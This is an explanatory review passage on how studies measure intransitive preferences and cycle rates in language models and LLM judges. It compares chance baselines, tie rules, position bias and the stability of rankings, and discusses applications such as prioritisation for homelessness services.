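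In *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026) extended the study to 20 models, including some from the Qwen, Mistral and Gemma families. They read token probabilities instead of counting sampled answers, and found substantial and systematic violations of transitivity in many models. They also varied the question format, the temperature (which controls how random the model's choices are), and whether the model saw its ten most recent choices.

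The temperature can determine whether a model passes the mixture test, because raising it moves both options' probabilities towards one half. Suppose a model makes each choice in a cycle with probability 0.8 at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 2, each probability falls to 2/3, exactly the most that a mixture allows, so the model passes even though only the temperature has changed. Temperature doesn't affect whether a model violates weak stochastic transitivity, because it never changes which option in a pair is more likely. A report of a mixture test should therefore state the temperature.

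### Several rankings as a prediction model

Chawla and colleagues tested the mixture idea in a different way, by checking whether several rankings predict a model's choices better than one. Their mixture Bradley–Terry model contains up to five rankings. For each question, it draws one ranking, then flips a fair coin with some probability α and otherwise follows that ranking's Bradley–Terry scores:

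P(A over B) = α/2 + (1 − α) × e^a/(e^a + e^b).

They included the coin flip because language models sometimes say they are picking at random or refuse to choose. They fitted the model to the same data they used in their strong-transitivity test.

The table gives the effective number of rankings, which reflects how often the fitted model uses each one. Two rankings used equally often count as 2, but if one accounts for 90% of the choices, they count as only 1.4. An asterisk marks fits that did not converge well.

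| Model | Jokes | Moral Machine | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 2.00 | 3.86 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 1.64* | 4.89 | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.00 | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 3.49* | 2.43 | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1.88 | 2.81* | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 1.00 | 2.85 | 1.11 | 2.97* |

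A model with more rankings can always fit the data used to fit it more closely, so Chawla and colleagues tested the mixture on pairs left out of the fitting. They divided the pairs into five groups, fitted the model on four and predicted the choices in the fifth, then repeated this for each group. In most cases, the mixture predicted at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry ranking, with or without coin flips. The gains were largest for the Moral Machine and half-lives, and small or absent for jokes and city populations.

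These gains are good evidence that one score per item is often too simple, but weaker evidence that models switch between rankings, because Chawla and colleagues didn't compare the mixture with a model that allows real cycles. Such a model also gives each item more than one number and might predict the unseen pairs just as well.

The mixture also leaves some violations unexplained. In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the effective number of rankings was 1.00, yet all eight had significant violations of strong transitivity. A single Bradley–Terry ranking with coin flips always satisfies strong transitivity, so it can't account for these violations. They include OLMo 3 7B's violations on half-lives, which were among the largest in the study.

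When a fit contains several rankings, they need not represent different values or points of view. In the fit for DeepSeek-R1 14B, two rankings that together account for 41% of choices put Denver, the 19th largest city in the United States, third among the 50 cities, while the most common ranking puts it 41st. On the Moral Machine, by contrast, Chawla and colleagues suggest that different rankings reflect different values. Answers from many people split into three rankings. The most common one (59%) tended to spare children and pregnant women, while another (26%) tended to spare doctors and executives. The fit for Gemma 4 31B contained only one ranking, which resembled the most common human one, with a correlation of 0.68.

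The exact number of rankings is uncertain. In tests on simulated data, the procedure recovered one to three rankings well but was less accurate with five, the largest number it allows. The estimates of 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B and 4.86 for OLMo 3 7B are close to that limit. The procedure also failed when coin flips dominated the choices. Chawla and colleagues note that they have not confirmed the rankings with independent evidence, such as the models' written reasoning.

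### Why the two studies can disagree

Wasson and colleagues found little support for mixtures, while Chawla and colleagues found that mixtures often improve predictions. Both results can be right, because an exact fit is a much higher standard than a better prediction. The mixture Bradley–Terry model includes coin flips, but any blend of Bradley–Terry rankings and coin flips is itself a mixture of rankings, so it can't exactly reproduce probabilities that fail the mixture test. It can still come closer to them than a single ranking does.

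Wasson and colleagues tested each presentation order separately, whereas Chawla and colleagues fitted their mixtures to answers pooled over four wordings and both orders. If a model follows one ranking within each of these eight conditions, but the ranking varies across them, the pooled answers are a mixture of rankings even though the model doesn't switch rankings when the same prompt is repeated. Chawla and colleagues showed that violations of strong transitivity remain within each condition, but they didn't fit the mixture to each condition separately.

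Sampled answers may contain variation that first-token probabilities don't capture. Some models in Chawla and colleagues' study reasoned before answering. If the reasoning focuses on a person's age in one answer and on their profession in another, each answer could follow a different ranking. Wasson and colleagues turned reasoning off, so their probabilities can't show this switching.

The two studies also used different models and items. Chawla and colleagues used open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters and 50 items per task, while the moral study used five models, all commercial systems or much larger open-weight models, and seven items per choice set. Checking the triangle inequalities in Chawla and colleagues' data, separately for each wording and order, would avoid these differences. If the violations were larger than sampling error allows, mixtures would still be useful for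 predicting those choices but could not fully explain them.

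## Reading published cycle rates of language models

A published cycle rate of 5% can be good or poor. To interpret it, a reader needs to know what the study counted, how many items it compared, how it ordered the options and treated ties, and how many answers it collected per pair. The reader also needs the rate that a chooser without preferences would get under the same rules. Few papers give this baseline, so the reader usually has to work it out.

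### Utility Engineering

Mazeika and colleagues sampled ten answers per pair with the options in each order and averaged the 20. They drew random triads from their 500 outcomes and calculated the share that formed a cycle. The rate falls as models score higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with a correlation of −0.79 between MMLU accuracy and the logarithm of the cycle rate. According to the paper, the rate drops below 1% for the largest models, but the paper's figure for GPT-4o is a base-10 logarithm of −1.61, or about 2.5%.

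The paper is unusual in reporting a random chooser's score on its measure. The score's base-10 logarithm is −0.484, which corresponds to a rate of about 33%. That is too high if every pair has a winner, but ties could explain the difference. The random chooser's average confidence (the average share of answers that went to the more popular option in a pair) was 58.7%. Twenty coin flips per pair would give 58.8% and would split 10–10 on 17.6% of pairs. With that many ties, the chance rate would be 14.0% for strict cycles alone and 31.9% if broken chains (A beats B and B beats C, but A and C tie) also counted. The second figure is close to the reported one, so the paper's "cycles" probably include broken chains. The paper doesn't state a tie rule, and the appendix it cites for the sampling of triads covers the study's limitations instead.

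GPT-4o's rate is about a thirteenth of the random chooser's, which rules out coin flips but not a noisy ranking. Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to GPT-4o's choices, and these predicted 92% of held-out pairs. If the other 8% were errors spread evenly over all pairs, 7.4% of triads would be cyclic. The observed rate is only 2.5%, which suggests that the wrongly predicted pairs mostly involve outcomes of similar utility, as they would under a noisy ranking. Simulating 20 answers per pair from the fitted utilities would show whether any cycles remain unexplained.

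The fall in cycles with capability has a similar problem. Average confidence also rises with MMLU accuracy (correlation 0.87). Random error causes most cycles among near-even pairs, and a more confident model has fewer of these. The fall in cycles may therefore largely reflect the rise in confidence. Brocai and Becker reached much the same conclusion about the ties in their data.

Mazeika and colleagues argue that a model that always answers "A" is expressing indifference. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it picked whichever came first. It picked the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car in both orders when the sum was $1,000. Averaging the two orders also made the fitted utilities more accurate across many models. But a model that adds a fixed bonus to the first option would behave the same way, so this evidence fits both indifference and position bias. Under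 either explanation, the average for such a pair is one half, and whether the pair counts toward the cycle rate depends on the tie rule. This matters most for the smaller models, which have the strongest order effects.

### EigenBench

In *EigenBench*, Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025) rank models by how well their answers fit a written set of values, using other models as judges. To check the quality of the judging, they tested five small models that had to pick a winner for every pair. In one condition, the judge discussed both answers and gave its verdict in a single reply. In the other, it first wrote a separate reflection on each answer, then saw both reflections when comparing the answers.

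| Judge | Verdicts that changed with order, single reply | With separate reflections | Cycle rate, single reply | With separate reflections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 42% | 28% | 11% | 6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 21% | 15% | 5% | 3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 15% | 7% | 3% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 45% | 27% | 15% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 19% | 7% | 3% |

The paper gives no chance rate for this test, but coin flips would produce 25%, so every judge does better than chance. A judge that always picked the first answer would have a cycle rate of 100%, because the published formula takes the three verdicts from prompts that show A before B, B before C and C before A. If the order within each prompt were random, that judge's rate would be 25%, the same as for coin flips.

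A judge that adds a fixed bonus to the first answer would also produce a cycle on every triad where its verdicts on all three pairs depend on the order of the answers. GPT-4.1 nano, in a single reply, picked the first answer in both orders on 42% of pairs. If those pairs were distributed at random, they would make up all three pairs in 7% of triads. They probably cluster among answers of similar quality, which would bring the figure closer to the observed 15%.

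Across the ten combinations of judge and condition in the table, the cycle rate and the share of order-dependent verdicts correlate at 0.96. Separate reflections may therefore help mostly by reducing position bias. Chang and colleagues collected verdicts on every pair in both orders, so they could test this by counting only the triads that form the same cycle in both orders.

### Written reasoning and the scoring rule

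Separate reflections reduced cycles in EigenBench, but *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* found more intransitivity when judges reasoned before answering. The two results are compatible because the EigenBench judges wrote out their reasoning in both conditions, whereas the other study compared judges that reasoned with judges that answered immediately.

It also measured how much reasoning narrows the probabilities. On RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with a known better answer, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's verdicts averaged 0.065 without reasoning and 0.002 with it, compared with 0.5 for an even split between two verdicts. After reasoning, GPT-4o gives nearly all the probability to one verdict. This can turn a win into a tie. Suppose a judge without reasoning picks A with probability 0.9 in one order and 0.3 in the other. The average is 0.6, so A wins.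 If reasoning pushes these probabilities to 1 and 0, the average is 0.5 and the pair is a tie. A comparison of cycle rates with and without reasoning therefore depends partly on the tie rule.

The ties also hide useful information. In one test on RewardBench, Llama-3.1-8B reasoned first and could declare a tie. Taking its most likely verdict in each order and then combining the two verdicts gave an accuracy of 56.7%. Combining the probabilities from both orders before taking the most likely verdict gave 73.1%.

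A scoring rule can create a cycle among items that the judge never compared. The study also had judges score each answer separately from 1 to 9, and tested several ways to compare the resulting score probabilities. One picks the answer that would more often get the higher score if each answer's score were drawn at random from its probabilities. Suppose answer A is equally likely to get 2, 4 or 9, answer B to get 1, 6 or 8, and answer C to get 3, 5 or 7. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in five of the nine possible score combinations. Each answer's average score is 5, so a rule that compares averages would call them equal.

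### The MINT test of improved options

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), of the Machine Intelligence and Normative Theory Lab (MINT), look for cycles where the right answer to one of the three comparisons is known. For *Incoherent Values?*, they wrote improved versions of outcomes from *Utility Engineering*. A model that picks an outcome A over an alternative B should also pick the improved version, A+, over B. If it picks A+ over A, A over B, and B over A+, it has made a cycle.

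If A+ always beats A, a cycle requires A to beat B and B to beat A+. Coin flips produce each result half the time, so the chance rate is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, the same as for an ordinary triad. This rate doesn't depend on how reliably the model recognizes the improvement. If the model picks A+ over A with probability *a*, the two cycles have probabilities *a*/4 and (1 − *a*)/4, which sum to 1/4.

A model with consistent but noisy preferences also produces these cycles when the improvement is small. Suppose A and B have equal Bradley–Terry scores, A+ scores 1 higher, and the model always picks A+ over A. It picks A over B half the time and B over A+ 27% of the time, so 13% of such triads are cyclic.

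The published results use a stricter measure than the cycle rate. For each of 100 outcomes, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three better and three worse versions, making a ladder of seven tiers. One ladder runs from a person feeling a faint flicker of contentment for ten minutes to the same person feeling happier than ever before. The researchers kept only ladders that GPT-5.5 ordered as intended. Each model then compared every tier with 30 fixed alternatives, ten times in each order. This gives 3,000 curves per model, each showing one ladder's win rate against one alternative from the lowest tier to the highest. A curve passes if the win rate never falls.

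According to MINT Lab's *Incoherent Values?*, an online presentation of the study, models picked the better of two tiers on the same ladder 97.3% of the time on average, but only 59.5% of their curves passed. Opus 4.6 scored 80.1% and 76.0% in its two settings. Reasoning raised the GPT-5.4 models' scores at every size.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
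| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

These models are among the newest with published results of this kind, though newer ones have since replaced them. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that models are less coherent than *Utility Engineering* suggested, and that coherence doesn't grow with capability. The second conclusion has some support, since GPT-5.4 mini scored higher than GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning. The first is harder to establish because the two studies measure different things.

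A fall in the win rate forms a cycle only if the rate drops from above one half to below it. If a model picks one tier over the alternative 90% of the time and the next tier 80% of the time, both tiers still beat the alternative, so there is no cycle. Any other fall violates strong stochastic transitivity, the condition that Chawla and colleagues tested, but not the weak form. A curve also has six steps, and it fails if any of them lowers the win rate. If each step had a 92% chance of not lowering the win rate, independently of the others, only 61% of curves would pass.

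Sampling error makes passing harder still. The paper's example of a passing curve has win rates of 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65, 0.75 and 0.90. If these were a model's true choice probabilities, and it gave 20 independent answers at each tier, its observed curve would pass 40% of the time. The real error is probably smaller, because the researchers set the temperature to zero, which makes repeated answers to the same prompt mostly identical. Running the whole test twice would show how many of the drops in win rate recur.

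The chance of passing at random depends on the same detail. With 20 independent coin flips per tier, 0.2% of curves would pass. If the ten answers in each order are always identical, each tier effectively has two coin flips, and 3.1% would pass. The base version of GLM-4.5, which was not trained to act as an assistant, scored 10.1%, not far above these rates.

A model can also pass when its choices don't depend on the tier. If it always picks the first option, the win rate is one half at every tier, which gives a flat curve, and a flat curve counts as a pass. This may help explain why Llama-3.1-8B, a much older and smaller model, scored 60.0%, slightly above GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues add measures of whether the win rate rises overall, which a flat curve would fail. They also test whether fitted utilities predict unseen choices better with the tiers in their true order than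 in a shuffled order.

### The rates side by side

The table lists these studies with four from earlier sections. An empty cell means the study's description of the test does not give that detail. For Ajayi and colleagues, the published rate is the share of curves that failed.

| Study | What the rate counts | Items | Orders, answers and ties | Published rate | Rate for coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
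| Mazeika and colleagues | Cyclic triads, probably with broken chains | 500 | Both orders, 20 answers averaged | 2.5% (GPT-4o) | 33% (reported in the paper) |
| Chang and colleagues | Cyclic triads | | One order per pair, one answer, no ties | 3–15% | 25% |
| Ajayi and colleagues | Curves with at least one fall | 7 tiers, 30 alternatives | Both orders, 20 answers averaged | 20–90% | 97–99.8% |
| Pokharel and colleagues | Cyclic triads | 325–698 | Random order, one answer | Plotted as curves | 25% |
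| Xu and colleagues | Cyclic triads | 3 | Both orders, four answers averaged | 0.2–2.9% (GPT-4-Turbo) | 25% |
| Wasson and colleagues | Tournaments with a cycle | 7 | Each order separately, token probabilities | 40% | 99.8% |
| Brocai and Becker | Cyclic triads | 200 | Both orders, split verdicts are ties | 0% | 3.1% |
| Wang and colleagues | Sets with any violation | 5 | Both orders, split verdicts are ties | 15–55% | 99.7% |

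A judge that chose by coin flip would have a cycle rate of only 3.1% under Brocai and Becker's rules, so a low rate in their study is much weaker evidence of consistency than a low rate in the other studies. Their small judges have lower published rates than GPT-4o, but that alone doesn't show that they are more consistent.

Dividing each rate by its chance rate would not make the studies comparable either. Chang et al. and Xu et al. both count cyclic triads against a 25% baseline, but averaging four answers over both orders removes much of the random error and position bias that remain in a single answer. The studies also use different items. Random triads from 500 outcomes, which range from receiving a kayak to an asteroid hitting the Earth, include many easy choices, while the tiers of a MINT ladder are close together by design.

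### Can LLMs Rank?

A low cycle rate doesn't show that a judge would give the same ranking again. Pokharel and colleagues measured both cycle rates and repeatability on tasks where the ranking could decide who gets help first. Three of their datasets came from homelessness services in St. Louis between 2021 and 2024, and covered 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people. The fourth was a sample of 500 visits to a hospital emergency department, described by vital signs, main complaint, medication and demographics.

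The judges were Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 8 billion parameters. All three are small and now old, but they could run on the researchers' own hardware, which was necessary because the records were sensitive. Each judge compared a random 40% of the pairs in each dataset, and the researchers estimated ζ from the triads that had results for all three pairs. They then combined the comparisons into a ranking and repeated the process with a new random sample of pairs. They measured agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. It is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for unrelated ones.

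The first word in each table cell is the model's place on ζ, and the second is its place on agreement between runs.

| People ranked | Llama | DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single adults | best, middle | worst, worst | middle, best |
| Families | best, worst | middle, middle | worst, best |
| Young people | best, middle | middle, worst | worst, best |
| Emergency patients | best, worst | middle, middle | worst, best |

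Llama had the fewest cycles on all four datasets. Qwen had the most cycles on three of them, yet its rankings were the most stable on all four. The order of the models doesn't show how large the differences were, but each measure had the same best model on every dataset, so the pattern is unlikely to be a coincidence.

The paper uses two imaginary judges to show that such a split is possible. One follows a fresh random ranking on each run and has no cycles, while the other repeats the same cyclic choices and always produces the same ranking. The seven-item example suggests how real judges could score differently on the two measures. Its four cyclic triads lower ζ to 0.71. Ranking the items by wins ties B with C and F with G but puts no pair in the wrong order, so τ with the perfect ranking is 19/21, or 0.90.

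Now suppose that on another run the model reverses three neighbouring pairs instead, picking B over A, D over C and F over E. The results fit the ranking B, A, D, C, F, E, G, so there are no cycles and ζ is 1. But three of the 21 pairs are in the opposite order, so τ is 0.71. Mistakes between distant items create many cycles but hardly change the ranking, while mistakes between neighbours change the ranking more and create few or no cycles. If Qwen tended to make the first kind of mistake and Llama the second, the two models would differ as they did. This explanation is untested, and Qwen's cycles could instead come from choices it repeats on every run.

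Agreement between runs also depends on how many comparisons go into the ranking. Pokharel and colleagues simulated Bradley–Terry judges with a ζ of 0.5, and agreement between two runs rose from about 0.55 with 20 items to 0.79 with 100, because each item took part in more comparisons. They also tested real judges on 30 people from a homelessness dataset. Using 40% of the pairs gave each person about 12 comparisons, against about 280 in the full set of families. Agreement was nearly always much higher in the full datasets, while the cycle rate stayed about the same. A small pilot can therefore estimate a judge's cycle rate but will usually underestimate the stability of the final ranking. If a pilot finds few cycles but poor agreement, collecting more comparisons may be enough to improve agreement.

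A stable ranking has to hold across prompts as well as across runs. Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to GPT-4o's choices in seven languages, and with different phrasings, option labels and deliberate typing errors. The utilities correlated strongly across these versions. This correlation is better evidence of a stable ranking than a low cycle rate, although two sets of utilities can correlate strongly and still order many close pairs differently.

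### Consistent judges can be wrong

In the simulations by Pokharel and colleagues, judges with a higher ζ also produced more accurate rankings. But every simulated judge followed the correct ranking with some random error, so fewer errors meant fewer cycles and greater accuracy. A real judge may follow the wrong ranking, for example by always giving priority to the household with the longer case file, and still score perfectly on both of their measures once it has compared every pair. Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge that their measures can't detect a perfectly consistent bias.

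Finding such a bias requires an outside standard, which may have faults of its own. The homelessness datasets include scores from the VI-SPDAT, a questionnaire that many communities used for years to decide who should get housing first. Earlier research cited by Pokharel and colleagues found that tools of this kind were racially biased and predicted outcomes poorly. A model that reproduced those scores exactly could produce cycles only among people with equal scores, but it would have the same faults as the questionnaire.
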